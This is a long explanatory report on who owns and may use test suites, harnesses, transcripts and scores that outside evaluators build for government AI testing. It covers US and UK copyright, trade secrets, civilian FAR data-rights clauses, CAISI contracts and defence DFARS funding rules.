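# Intellectual property and data rights in contractor-built AI evaluation tools

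## What outside evaluators build for governments, and what can be owned

Governments test AI models for dangerous abilities and security flaws, and they buy part of that work from outside evaluators, which are firms, nonprofits and universities that build or run such tests. Nearly everything an evaluator delivers is information: software, test questions and answers, records of test runs, and a report. Intellectual property law and the contract determine what each side may do with it afterwards.

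The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began one such purchase with a notice seeking contractors to help test models' chemical and biological abilities, with replies due by November 2024. The work included question-and-answer sets for automated testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful help out of a model) and human uplift studies, which compare how well non-experts carry out expert laboratory procedures with and without AI assistance. If an evaluator wins such a contract and delivers a test of models' biology knowledge, the agency may want to run it again on next year's models, lend it to another agency, or keep the questions out of circulation. The evaluator may want to sell the same test to an AI company and publish the scores. NIST's notice was market research and contained no terms on who may copy, sell, publish or withhold such a test, and payment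 alone does not decide it.

NIST was buying for its US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order of 29 September that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). This report uses CAISI, the name on the unit's earlier documents. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a government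 body that tests models itself and also pays outside groups to build tests. The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act and has sought evaluation work by public tender.

### The parts of a delivery

A single contract can produce several kinds of work, and copyright treats them differently. The test suite consists of the tasks, answer keys and scoring rules. The harness is the software that gives a model the tasks, and a transcript is the record of everything the model received and produced during a test. The table shows how US copyright law applies to a test of biological knowledge.

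| Part | What it holds | US copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Code that gives the model its tasks and tools, records its replies and computes scores | Yes, as a computer program |
| Tasks | Written questions and laboratory problems | Yes, in the wording; none in the biology |
| Answer keys and scoring rules | Correct answers, and rubrics for partial credit | Yes for a written rubric; little or none for a bare list of answers |
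| Test environments | Simulated laboratory software, files and databases for the model to work in | Yes for original code and text; parts taken from others keep their own owners |
| Human baseline data | How novices and experts did on the same tasks | None in the measurements |
| Transcripts | The evaluator's prompts and the model's replies | Yes for original prompts; usually none for the replies |
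| Scores | Accuracy and other results | None |
| Written report | Methods, findings, charts | Yes for text and charts; none in the findings |

Much of this may exist before the contract starts. Evaluators rarely write a new harness for each customer, and they may take some of their questions from a collection built up over years. Contract lawyers separate this pre-existing material from what the government paid for, and many disputes over rights depend on which of the two categories an item belongs to.

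### Copyright in code, questions and facts

Copyright arises as soon as a person fixes an original work in a file or on paper, whether or not anyone publishes it. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions for use in a computer to bring about a certain result, and a harness plainly fits that definition. Questions and rubrics are literary works, which include anything expressed in words or numbers.

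Copyright protects only expression. A second evaluator who reads a question about how a virus enters a cell may not copy the wording, but may write a new question on the same point. The evaluator may also build a new test on the same plan, because copyright does not cover methods of testing.

Copyright does not protect facts either. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its white pages listings to Feist, a publisher of directories for wider areas, and Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to detect copying. The Court still ruled for Feist. Justice O'Connor reasoned that the first person to report a fact has discovered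 it, not created it, and that hard work in collecting facts does not give the collector a copyright. An original selection or arrangement of facts can be copyrighted, but the protection is thin, since a competitor may still take the facts and arrange them differently.

A model's score on a biology test is a fact in this sense. So are the results of the people who took the same test for comparison, however much it cost to get them. This affects uplift studies most, because they need laboratories, volunteers and months of supervision. NIST has published draft guidance on these studies, which is open for comment until February 2027. An evaluator that runs one gets a US copyright in its protocol and report, but not in the measurements. The thin protection is worth more for test suites. An evaluator that picks 300 questions out of several thousand, balancing subject and difficulty, may hold a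 copyright in that selection even if other people wrote every question in it.

European law protects databases somewhat more than US law does. The EU and the UK both recognise a separate database right, which protects substantial investment in gathering or checking a database's contents. A large body of baseline results might qualify for this right even if it has no protection in the United States. However, the EU's Court of Justice does not count money spent on creating data, as opposed to collecting data that already exist, and it is hard to say whether test results are created or collected.

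Transcripts raise a different problem, because a machine wrote much of the text. In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects AI output only where a human author determined enough of its expressive elements, and that supplying prompts is not enough. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), adds that including AI-generated material in a larger human work does not remove the copyright in the whole. The courts have so far agreed with the Office that a work needs a human author. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had tried to register a picture made by his own AI system (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

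The model's part of a transcript therefore probably has no copyright owner in the United States. The same reasoning applies to a test suite that the evaluator used a model to draft. Anyone may copy questions taken straight from the model's output, but if a biologist rewrote the questions, or selected and ordered them, copyright protects the biologist's contribution. An evaluator that licenses a largely machine-written test suite to a government may hold fewer rights in it than either party assumes.

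British law takes the opposite position, at least on paper. Section 9(3) of the UK's copyright statute treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. In a test run, that person could be the evaluator or, conceivably, the model's developer. Few people have relied on the provision, and the government leans towards repealing it in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), according to Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*. An evaluator would therefore be unwise to depend on section 9(3) for ownership of its transcripts.

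### Secrecy and contract

For many test suites, secrecy matters more than copyright. Once the questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memorization rather than skill. Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because others do not know it, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder can sue someone who steals the information or breaks a confidence, but not a rival who works out the same thing independently. Publication permanently ends the protection.

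An evaluator can therefore lose a trade secret through its own contract. If it delivers an answer key under a licence that lets the agency release the key to anyone, the key stops being a trade secret once the agency releases it. The evaluator would still own the copyright in the wording, but the test would have lost most of its value.

Copyright and secrecy can coexist before that point. An American owner must normally register a work before suing over it, and registration ordinarily means depositing a copy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Secure Tests Rulemaking* sets out a special procedure for confidential examinations, in which the owner files a redacted copy and staff look at the whole test at an appointment. Since November 2017, owners have also been able to register the contents of a test bank as a group. The rules are written for human candidates supervised at a test centre or, since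 2020, remotely with equivalent safeguards, so it is doubtful whether a question bank for AI models would qualify.

A contract can restrict the use of information that no property right covers. Nobody owns an evaluation score, but an evaluator can still be bound by a promise not to publish it. That promise binds only those who made it, whereas copyright also binds people who never agreed to anything. If a confidential score leaks to a newspaper, the agency may have a claim against whoever leaked it, but it has no copyright claim against the newspaper for printing the number.

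The model's developer, a third party, often has terms of its own. It may give access before release only if transcripts stay confidential, because they could reveal what an unreleased system can do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists voluntary agreements with both developers and evaluators among the centre's tasks. Two agreements with different signatories can therefore apply to the same transcript, and an evaluator with the agency's permission to publish it may still need the developer's.

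### Ownership and licences

A copyright consists of separate rights, which the owner can transfer one at a time. Three of the rights in the U.S. Code matter most for a test suite. To copy the questions onto its own machines, an agency needs the right to reproduce the work. To revise them when they become too easy for newer models, it needs the right to prepare derivative works. If it wants to release them to the public, it also needs the right to distribute copies. An agency does not get any of these rights merely by holding the files or having paid for them.

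An agency can get rights in a test suite by assignment, which transfers ownership, or by licence, which gives permission to use it. Under a non-exclusive licence, the agency can use the suite, and the evaluator can still use it, sell it to an AI company or license it to another government. An exclusive licence bars everyone else, including the evaluator, from using the suite within the licence's scope. American law therefore treats an exclusive licence, but not a non-exclusive one, as a transfer of copyright ownership. After a full assignment, the evaluator would need permission to reuse its own questions, so evaluators with a stock of pre-existing material resist assignment.

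In US procurement rules, "data rights" usually means the government's licence to use, change, share or release material that the contractor still owns. "Data" here covers recorded information of almost any form.

Under American law, a buyer can own a commissioned work from the start only if it is a "work made for hire", whose legal author is the employer or commissioning party. Whatever employees write within the scope of their jobs qualifies automatically, so an evaluator owns the questions its salaried biologists write. A commissioned work qualifies only if both sides sign a document agreeing that it is a work made for hire and it falls into one of nine categories, two of which are tests and answer material for tests.

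Congress had examinations for people in mind, and it is unsettled whether a question set for an AI model counts as a "test", though the ordinary meaning of the word supports it. Software is not on the list, so a harness from an outside firm would have to qualify under another heading, such as a contribution to a collective work. A careful buyer who wants to own the harness has the firm assign the copyright.

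The rule matters just as much when an evaluator hires its own contractors. An evaluator may pay outside virologists for each question they write, and the virologists own those questions unless they have signed the rights away. If they haven't, the evaluator cannot pass those rights on to a government.

### Works by government staff

If CAISI's own employees write a test suite as part of their official duties, it has no copyright in the United States. Section 105 of the U.S. Code's copyright title withholds protection from works of the US government, which include the work of its officers and employees but not its contractors. The agency can keep the test suite secret, but if the questions get out, it cannot use American copyright to stop anyone copying them. The House of Representatives committee that reported the 1976 copyright bill saw no reason, however, to deny the government copyright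 in other countries. The government can also own American copyrights transferred to it, so an agency can end up with stronger rights in a contractor's questions than in those its own staff wrote.

The committee chose not to set a general rule for contractors. It had heard the argument that private copyright in publicly funded work makes the public pay twice, and the reply that copyright gives people a reason to produce and distribute such work. It expected agencies to withhold copyright when they hired an outsider merely in place of an employee, but thought that doing so in many other cases would be unfair or would hold back important works. It therefore left the choice to legislation, agency regulations and contract terms. The committee added that the government needs permission to publish a private copyrighted work, and that publishing it does not weaken the copyright.

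In Britain, by contrast, the Crown is the first owner of copyright in what its officers and servants make in the course of their duties, under section 163 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. UK AISI can therefore attach licence terms to software that its own staff write, as it has with Inspect, its open-source harness. Where civil servants and an evaluator's employees are joint authors of a test suite, Crown copyright covers only the civil servants' contribution. Crown copyright lasts 125 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, or 50 years from commercial publication if that comes within the first 75.

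The Crown can also acquire copyright by assignment, according to The National Archives' *Crown copyright* page, but it has to ask for it. The National Archives tells departments that commission reports and research that copyright rests by default with the author or the author's employer. It says they should consider a clause assigning copyright to the Crown, or at least obtain a licence to publish and use the material or ensure that it is released under an open licence. Otherwise, a department may have to seek the author's permission to reuse work it commissioned. Departments also need to consider the page layout, because a contractor that publishes its own report owns a separate copyright in the typographical arrangement.

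## How civilian US contracts assign rights in test suites and software

Congress left rights in contractors' work largely to agency regulations and contract terms. For civilian agencies, the main regulation is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for agencies, put the FAR's standard clauses into their contracts. The general clause on information is 52.227-14, *Rights in Data-General* (2014). Defence contracts follow separate rules, and the DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* directs contracting officers to them.

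The government began rewriting the whole FAR in 2025. It changed much of Part 27, which covers patents, data and copyrights, but the law firm PilieroMazza lists 52.227-14 among the key clauses that stayed the same. The May 2014 text of that clause is therefore still current.

### New work and unlimited rights

The clause's definition of data excludes only material incidental to running the contract, such as cost and pricing records. It therefore covers everything an evaluator typically delivers, including scores and measurements that copyright does not protect.

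The clause treats computer software as a separate category of data. Software covers programs, source code and the design details needed to recreate a program. It does not cover computer databases, which are collections of recorded information that a computer stores and processes. A harness is software, and a file of questions and answers that the harness loads is a database. Some tests combine software with other data. For example, a cybersecurity task may consist of written instructions, a simulated server and a scoring script, and the rules for software apply to the server and the script but not to the instructions.

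The government gets unlimited rights in all data "first produced in the performance of this contract". The clause does not define that phrase, but its ordinary meaning covers anything that first comes into existence while the evaluator is carrying out the contract. If an evaluator already has 2,000 biology questions when it signs the contract and then writes 300 more for the agency, only the 300 are first produced under the contract. On this reading, it doesn't matter who paid for them, so an evaluator that overspends and finishes the job with its own money has probably still produced them under the contract. Under defence rules, by contrast, rights depend mainly on who funded the development.

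Revised questions are harder to classify. If the evaluator rewrites 200 of its old questions to make them more difficult, only the new wording is first produced under the contract. In a three-sentence question, the old and new wording may be impossible to separate, and the clause has no rule for dividing them. An evaluator can at least keep a dated copy of its question bank from the day it signs the contract.

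Unlimited rights let the government use, disclose, copy, adapt and publicly distribute the data for any purpose, and permit others to do the same. An agency with unlimited rights in a test suite may publish the answer key or give the questions to the evaluator's competitors. The evaluator can still use and sell what it wrote, and can generally publish the data, subject to exceptions in paragraph (d) of the clause. But it cannot sell an AI company exclusive access to questions that the agency is free to give away.

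The government's rights in new data do not depend on delivery, because the clause mentions delivery only for other kinds of data, such as manuals. The government therefore also has rights in discarded drafts and transcripts that stay on the evaluator's servers. However, the evaluator has to hand over a file only if the contract lists it as a deliverable or the agency orders it under a companion clause in the codified FAR, 52.227-16, which lets an agency order further data for up to three years after it accepts the work. An agency that wants the transcripts as well as the scores should list the transcripts as deliverables.

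### Permission to assert copyright

An evaluator may assert copyright without prior permission in a scientific or technical article that draws on contract data and appears in a journal, conference proceedings or similar publication. It needs the contracting officer's advance written permission to assert copyright in any other data first produced under the contract, including the harness, the questions, the scoring rubrics and any report delivered only to the agency.

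An evaluator without permission still has a copyright in its new questions, but it has promised the government not to assert it. It is less clear whether a third party who copied the questions could rely on a promise made only to the government, and few evaluators would want to litigate the issue.

Permission also changes the government's rights. The clause grants unlimited rights "except as provided in paragraph (c)", which deals with copyright. Once the evaluator has permission, paragraph (c) replaces those unlimited rights with a worldwide, irrevocable licence that is free of further charge. For software, the licence lets the government and those acting on its behalf copy the program, adapt it, and perform or display it publicly, but not distribute copies to the public. For all other data, the licence also allows public distribution.

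Permission prevents the agency from releasing the harness, which many evaluators are happy to publish anyway, but it does not stop the agency from releasing the questions, which a typical evaluator most needs to keep secret. The evaluator still gets some protection for the questions, because the licence covers only acts by the government or on its behalf, so a rival firm could not rely on it to copy them for its own business. To keep new questions confidential, the evaluator needs a separate term in the contract.

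Under the older codified text of Part 27, contracting officers usually grant permission to claim copyright when it would help the data reach users. Exceptions include data intended mainly for the government's internal use and data whose distribution the government decides to limit in the national interest. A secret test of a model's knowledge of pathogens could fall under either exception, so the evaluators with the most sensitive questions may find permission hardest to get.

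Alternate IV, one of five optional variations on the clause, lets the contractor assert copyright in any data first produced under the contract without asking permission, unless the contract provides otherwise. The government gets the same licence as when it grants permission individually, which does not allow it to distribute software to the public. Under the codified guidance, Alternate IV is mainly for basic and applied research at universities, though agencies may use it elsewhere. A university laboratory could therefore hold an enforceable copyright in a new harness from the start, while a company doing identical work under the basic clause would first need permission.

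### Material the evaluator already had

The government gets unlimited rights in any pre-existing material an evaluator delivers, unless the material qualifies for protection and the evaluator follows the procedure for protecting it. The evaluator also needs written permission to include pre-existing data in a delivery, unless it identifies the data and grants the government a suitable licence.

Software qualifies fairly easily as "restricted computer software" under the clause. It must have been developed at private expense and be a trade secret, confidential commercial information or simply copyrighted. Minor modifications do not change its status, so an evaluator that adapts its own harness to a new model's interface during the contract probably keeps its protection. A new scoring engine would be harder to classify as a minor modification.

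Question banks have a harder test to meet than software. Data other than software can qualify as limited rights data, but only if they are confidential and relate to "items, components, or processes developed at private expense". Drawings for a pump fit that wording, but it is doubtful whether a set of virology questions relates to any item or process. Alternate I removes this requirement, so confidential data qualify if they were themselves developed at private expense. An evaluator whose main asset is a private question bank has good reason to ask for Alternate I before signing.

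The basic clause lets the evaluator withhold qualifying material if it identifies what it is withholding and supplies a functional description. For software, the description covers where the program comes from, what it does and how well it must perform, but excludes the code. Such a description is of little use to an agency that wants to run the tests itself. Under Alternates II and III, the agency can require delivery, and the evaluator marks the material with a notice that restricts its use.

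Alternate II provides the notice for limited rights data. The agency may copy and use the data internally, but needs the evaluator's written permission to disclose it outside the government or use it for manufacturing. The contract can list exceptions, such as disclosure to an outside reviewer, as long as the recipient may not use or disclose the data further. The clause does not count test questions stored in a database as software, so this notice is the one that applies to an electronic question bank.

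Alternate III covers restricted software, and its terms are dated. The agency may run the program on the computer it acquired the program for, on a replacement, or on a backup machine if that computer fails. It may also modify the program and share it with support contractors. A modern harness may start hundreds of temporary machines in a commercial data centre for a single test run, and it is hard to say which of them is the computer the agency acquired the program for. The notice allows the contract to set out other rights, and the parties would do well to include them.

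The government receives unlimited rights in data delivered without a restrictive marking, and it is not liable for disclosing them. The evaluator has six months to ask permission to add a missing notice and must show that the omission was accidental and that the notice is justified. It cannot add the notice if the agency has already released the data without restriction. Where Alternate III applies, a standard copyright notice alone limits the government's use of the software but does not require the government to keep it secret.

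If an agency thinks a marking is unjustified, the contracting officer must write to the evaluator and allow 60 days for a justification. If the evaluator does not reply, the agency may cancel the marking after the 60 days. If the officer rejects the justification and the head of the contracting office agrees, the evaluator has 90 days to sue, and the agency must respect the marking until the matter is settled. Under Alternate V, the agency can inspect withheld data at the evaluator's premises for up to three years after accepting the last deliverable.

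The evaluator must also obtain from its subcontractors any rights it owes the government. If a virologist hired to write questions will not agree, the evaluator must tell the contracting officer and may not award the subcontract without written authorisation. This contractual duty is in addition to the copyright problem that arises with freelance authors.

The table sets out how the clause applies to the main parts of a delivery.

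| Material | Government's rights |
|---|---|
| New harness, no copyright permission | Unlimited |
| New harness, with permission or under Alternate IV | Copying, adaptation and public display by or for the government; no distribution of copies to the public |
| New questions and answer keys, no copyright permission | Unlimited |
| New questions and answer keys, with permission or under Alternate IV | The same licence as for a harness, plus distribution to the public |
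| Private harness, delivered with the Alternate III notice | Use on specified computers, backup, modification, sharing with support contractors |
| Private question bank that qualifies, delivered with the Alternate II notice | Use inside the government; disclosure outside only with permission or for listed purposes |
| Older material delivered unmarked | Treated as unlimited |

### Special works

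The general clause is written for work that both sides will go on using. FAR clause 52.227-17, on "special works", is for cases where the agency wants control. The government again has unlimited rights, but the contractor may not use, release or publish what it first produced under the contract without written permission, unless the contract provides otherwise. The contractor also needs permission to assert copyright, even in journal articles. If the government wants the copyright itself, the contracting officer can direct the contractor to assign it. The contractor also indemnifies the government against claims that the work infringes copyright or invades someone's privacy.

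This suits an agency commissioning a secret test much better than 52.227-14 does. The agency could stop the evaluator from selling the questions to AI companies or using them in a paper. If the evaluator assigned it the copyright, the agency could also enforce that copyright against anyone who copied the questions. The evaluator could not spread its costs over several customers, so it would presumably charge more.

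Under the older codified guidance, special works were mainly things made for the government's own use, such as agency histories, training films and investigative reports. They also included software that was sensitive to an agency's mission and could harm that mission if released. A harness for testing models' ability to break into networks could plausibly fit that description. But the guidance tended to exclude data from a contractor's own research or experiments, so a human uplift study would fit poorly.

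### The rewrite of Part 27

The 2025 rewrite removed the instruction to use 52.227-17. According to PilieroMazza, the clause survives, but no rule now prescribes it. Part 27 instead requires the contract to state the government's rights to use, disclose, modify, distribute and reproduce a special work, and authorises agencies to negotiate the terms. An agency can still propose the old clause, but an evaluator can more easily ask for milder terms, such as agreeing to keep the questions secret for two years while retaining the copyright. A contracting officer with little experience of test suites might leave out a right that the standard clause would have secured, such as the right to demand assignment of the copyright.

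The rewrite also deleted 52.227-18, the clause for existing works, and left the terms to negotiation. Existing works are those the agency buys as they stand, which could include a finished question bank.

It also deleted 52.227-19, a commercial software licence clause that was never mandatory. PilieroMazza notes that agencies must still buy commercial software under the licences customarily offered to the public, as long as those licences comply with federal law and meet the government's needs. An evaluator that sells its harness by subscription can therefore start from its own standard terms.

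The deletion of 52.227-23 also affects bidders. The clause allowed the government to obtain unlimited rights in the technical data in a winning proposal, except on pages the bidder had identified for exclusion. Agencies now negotiate a licence instead. Bidders for evaluation work may include sample tasks to demonstrate their ability, and these could be among their best questions.

The rewrite also removed a policy section that required agencies to balance their need for data against contractors' proprietary interests. It moved the advice to acquire only essential rights from the regulation to the FAR Companion, a separate guide. An evaluator that objects to an agency's demand for all rights now has less regulatory text to cite.

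These changes took effect before the government had formally amended the FAR. Agencies adopted the new text through class deviations, which instruct contracting officers to use replacement wording instead of the codified regulation. For example, the Department of Energy's *PF 2026-26 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 27*, dated 7 January 2026, requires the department's offices to follow the new Part 27 and the new versions of clauses 52.227-1 to 52.227-23. Part 27 in the Code of Federal Regulations may therefore contain rules that the agency no longer applies.

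Formal rulemaking began in June 2026, when OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three releases of proposed rules. The second release, on 18 September, included Part 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). The public had 31 days to comment (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). No final rule for Part 27 appears to have followed by early December. Wiley warns that the proposals in this phase have gone further than the deviation text, so the final Part 27 may differ from the version agencies adopted in 2025 and 2026.

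The new rules may also be less permanent than the old ones. Under one of the June proposals, every FAR section not required by statute would expire after four years unless the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, renewed it. The law firm Schwabe notes that an expired section would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a further rulemaking removed it. Federal statute requires the FAR to address rights in technical data, but how much of Part 27's detail the statute requires is debatable.

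An evaluator with several federal customers may soon hold contracts under the old codified text, the deviation text and the final rule at once. Changes to the regulation do not by themselves alter a signed contract, so the evaluator has to check the wording and date of each contract's data clause.

### The CAISI agreements

CAISI's chemical and biological benchmarks show how uncertain the assignment of rights can be. NIST posted the solicitation on 22 April 2025 and later extended the deadline for quotations from 9 May to 17 June. In August it chose five organisations: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. NIST's award notice gives a total ceiling of $3 million, a base year from 18 August 2025 and four further one-year ordering periods.

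The agreements are basic ordering agreements, which set terms for future orders but do not commit the government to buy anything. Only the orders are binding contracts. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* (2025), an entry in a commercial database of federal awards, shows one order to SecureBio for $331,800, dated 17 October 2025. Signature Science (2025) announced its selection the same month and said its services include red-teaming and human uplift studies.

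The structure affects what counts as "first produced". If the general clause applies to each order separately, questions that SecureBio writes under one order are not first produced under the next, though the government keeps the rights it obtained under the first. But if an evaluator writes questions between orders at its own expense, it could treat them as private material when the next order begins, provided it can prove when it wrote them.

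The general clause may not apply at all. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), a notice from the solicitation stage, describes the work as commercial services to be bought under FAR subpart 13.5, a simplified procedure for commercial purchases. The FAR treats commercial purchases differently from custom government work, on the theory that the government should buy on roughly the terms other customers get.

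NIST posted the solicitation a week after the executive order that started the FAR rewrite, and before replacement text appeared, so this section starts with the older codified rules. Under those rules, a commercial contract includes standard terms (52.212-4) and a list of clauses that implement statutes and executive orders (52.212-5), neither of which allocates rights in data. Part 12, on commercial purchases, directs agencies to acquire only the rights in technical data that the public customarily receives with a commercial product, and to take commercial software under its usual licence.

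By contrast, the codified Part 27 directs contracting officers to include 52.227-14 when they expect a contractor to produce data. Part 12 prevails where the two parts conflict. A contracting officer may still add 52.227-14 to a commercial contract through an addendum, and has good reason to do so when the contractor is writing something new. The policy on customary licences works well for software that already has customers, but no customary licence exists for a set of questions written for one agency.

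A purchase of this kind therefore most likely carries no data clause by default. If the contracting officer doesn't add one, the evaluator owns the copyright in its employees' work, and the agency has whatever permission the order gives it. A court would probably also find that the agency has an implied licence to use the test suite for its obvious purpose. That licence would presumably let CAISI run the questions against new models, but it might not cover giving them to another agency or publishing them.

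The government could argue that the missing clause applies by law. Under the Christian doctrine, named after a 1963 case, courts read mandatory clauses into federal contracts that omit them if the clauses express a deeply rooted procurement policy. The argument would be difficult here because the rules for commercial purchases point towards a different policy.

The rights terms that the five organisations agreed to are unknown, because the public notices do not describe them. NIST's listing names a request for quotation and four amendments as attachments but does not reproduce their contents. Three of the amendments answered bidders' questions, and one of these also changed the earlier answer to question 19. The fourth revised the statement of work and the instructions to bidders. Any of these documents could include 52.227-14, a special-works term or a licence written for the purpose.

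The same question arises in another CAISI purchase. In September 2025 NIST placed an order worth up to $2.1 million with Analygence, a small business, for tasks that test models' cybersecurity abilities. HigherGov's *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* (2025), an entry in another contracts database, lists the order as a commercial purchase. NIST placed it under an existing contract for cybersecurity and privacy support, so any data clause may be in that parent contract, which was not set up specifically for AI testing. The order pays for hours of labour, so if the general clause applies, nearly everything Analygence writes in those hours is first produced under the contract.

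NIST's *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025) asked later that month about firms that could create test data as a commercial service, check data the government already held, and translate texts between any two of 19 languages. The notice was market research and did not mention rights. Checking and translation would complicate the assignment of rights, because the contractor would be adding to someone else's work. For example, a translator might produce a Yoruba version of a question under the contract when another evaluator owns the English original. Under 52.227-14, the government would have unlimited rights in the translator's contribution, but the clause would not expand the government's licence to the original.

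In an earlier notice, from March, NIST (2025) also sought help with tests of software engineering and AI research abilities, including measurements of how long human experts take and infrastructure for generating new tasks. Because a task generator is software and the tasks it generates are mostly data other than software, CAISI could distribute the tasks to the public but not the generator under the general clause with copyright permission.

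Some agencies write their own terms instead of relying on the standard clauses. The contract terms reproduced in *Learn More Breathe Better 2025-2026 Community Subcontract Program* (2025), from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), give the institute unlimited rights to "and ownership of" all deliverables. This wording may not give the institute the copyright, because owning a deliverable could mean owning only the copy.

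GSA, which runs many government-wide contracts, would go further for purchases of AI systems under its *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*. The government would own all "Custom Developments", even in a commercial purchase, and the clause would override conflicting commercial terms. Whether the clause covered a test suite would depend on its definitions and on whether the buying agency's contract included it.

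CAISI's future orders may also fall under different rules than its first ones. The codified FAR requires agencies to review basic ordering agreements every year and update them. Parts 12 and 13, on commercial and simplified purchases, were in the same September 2026 release as Part 27, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. If NIST uses all four extra ordering periods, the agreements will run until August 2030, and two test suites ordered from the same evaluator could carry different rights.

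## Government-purpose rights and the funding test in US defence contracts

In defence contracts, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid for development, whereas the general civilian clause gives the government unlimited rights in whatever an evaluator first produces under the contract, whoever paid for it.

| Who paid | Rights in technical data | Rights in software |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited | Unlimited |
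| Both | Government-purpose, normally for five years, then unlimited | Government-purpose, normally for five years, then unlimited |
| The evaluator alone | Limited | Restricted |

Government-purpose rights let the government use the material freely and share it with outsiders for government work, while the evaluator keeps exclusive commercial rights. Limited rights largely restrict technical data to use within the government. Restricted rights do much the same for software and, unless the contract provides otherwise, allow a program to run on only one computer at a time.

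An evaluator with a military customer can therefore keep more control over what it builds than one with a civilian customer, provided its accounts show who paid for the work.

### The rules now in force

The defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has its own supplement to the FAR, the DFARS. Since 1 February 2026, its contracting officers have used a rewritten Part 227 in place of the codified one. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* introduced the new text, which stays in force until the department rescinds it or makes a formal rule. The department's list of these deviations, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, showed no later revision of Part 227 as of April 2026. However, the department revised several other parts in August and September, according to Wiley's *Deconstructing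 the DFARS Overhaul*, so evaluators should check the date on the clause in their own contracts.

The rewrite kept the funding test. The notice for a webinar on the changes, *Restructured, Streamlined, Ready*, describes them as restructuring, consolidation and plainer language, which is mostly accurate.

| Subject | Codified DFARS | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Technical data and software | Separate clauses, 252.227-7013 and 252.227-7014 | One clause, 252.227-7989 |
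| Small-business research awards | 252.227-7018 | 252.227-7993 |
| Government challenges to claimed restrictions | Separate clauses for data and software | One clause, 252.227-7997 |
| Length of government-purpose rights | Five years, with advice on when to agree longer | Five years and still negotiable, but without the advice |
| Software built on earlier deliveries | A paragraph preserving the government's rights in unchanged code | No such paragraph in the general clause |

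The last change is probably less serious than it looks. The codified software clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), preserved the government's rights in the unchanged parts of any delivered program that the contractor later built into a new one. The combined clause omits that provision, but it still requires contractors to deliver material with whatever rights the government already has in it. If an evaluator adds features to a government-funded harness and delivers it again, the government therefore keeps its unlimited rights in the old code.

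The new text also contains drafting errors. The policy section refers to exceptions in paragraphs (12) to (15) of a list that ends at (11), and the clause's list of unlimited rights jumps from item (xi) to item (xvii). The errors do not seem to change the basic scheme, but both sides could argue over them in a dispute.

The funding test applies even when the government buys the work as a commercial service. The combined clause still belongs in a commercial contract if the evaluator must deliver technical data related to a service that the government partly paid to develop. The DFARS clauses do not automatically apply to "other transactions", the flexible agreements that defence agencies often use for prototypes. The parties to these agreements negotiate the rights themselves.

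### Whose money counts

The test concerns the cost of development, so it matters when a harness counts as "developed". Under the deviation, a computer program is developed once it has run successfully and been tested enough to convince reasonable people skilled in the field that it should do its job. A harness that has already tested several models and scored them correctly meets that standard, but a design document with some untested code does not. If the harness met the standard before the contract began, the evaluator has a good argument that money the government later spends on fixing bugs did not pay for its development.

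"Private expense" covers costs that a company charges to its indirect cost pools and costs that it does not allocate to any government contract. An indirect cost pool collects shared expenses, such as a company's own research programme, and spreads them across all its work. The government may reimburse part of the pool through overhead rates, but the costs still count as private expense. Spending on a harness also counts if the evaluator funds it with income from AI companies and charges none of the cost to a government contract.

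When the defence department adopted this scheme in 1995, some commenters expected contractors to manipulate their accounts to gain rights. The department replied in *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Rights in Technical Data* (1995) that cost-accounting rules already prohibited this, because engineering costs that belong to a particular contract are direct costs and generally cannot go into an indirect pool. By the same reasoning, an evaluator cannot make its biologists' work on the government's questions count as privately funded by booking their hours to overhead.

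Development has mixed funding when a company charges part of the cost directly to a government contract and pays the rest privately. Neither side has to pay a minimum share. In 1995, some commenters wanted contractors to pay at least half before they could limit the government to government-purpose rights. Another complained that the government could obtain those rights in an otherwise private product by contributing a trivial amount. The Department of Defense rejected a threshold because government-purpose rights mostly arise where the two sides' costs cannot be separated, which makes measuring exact shares impractical.

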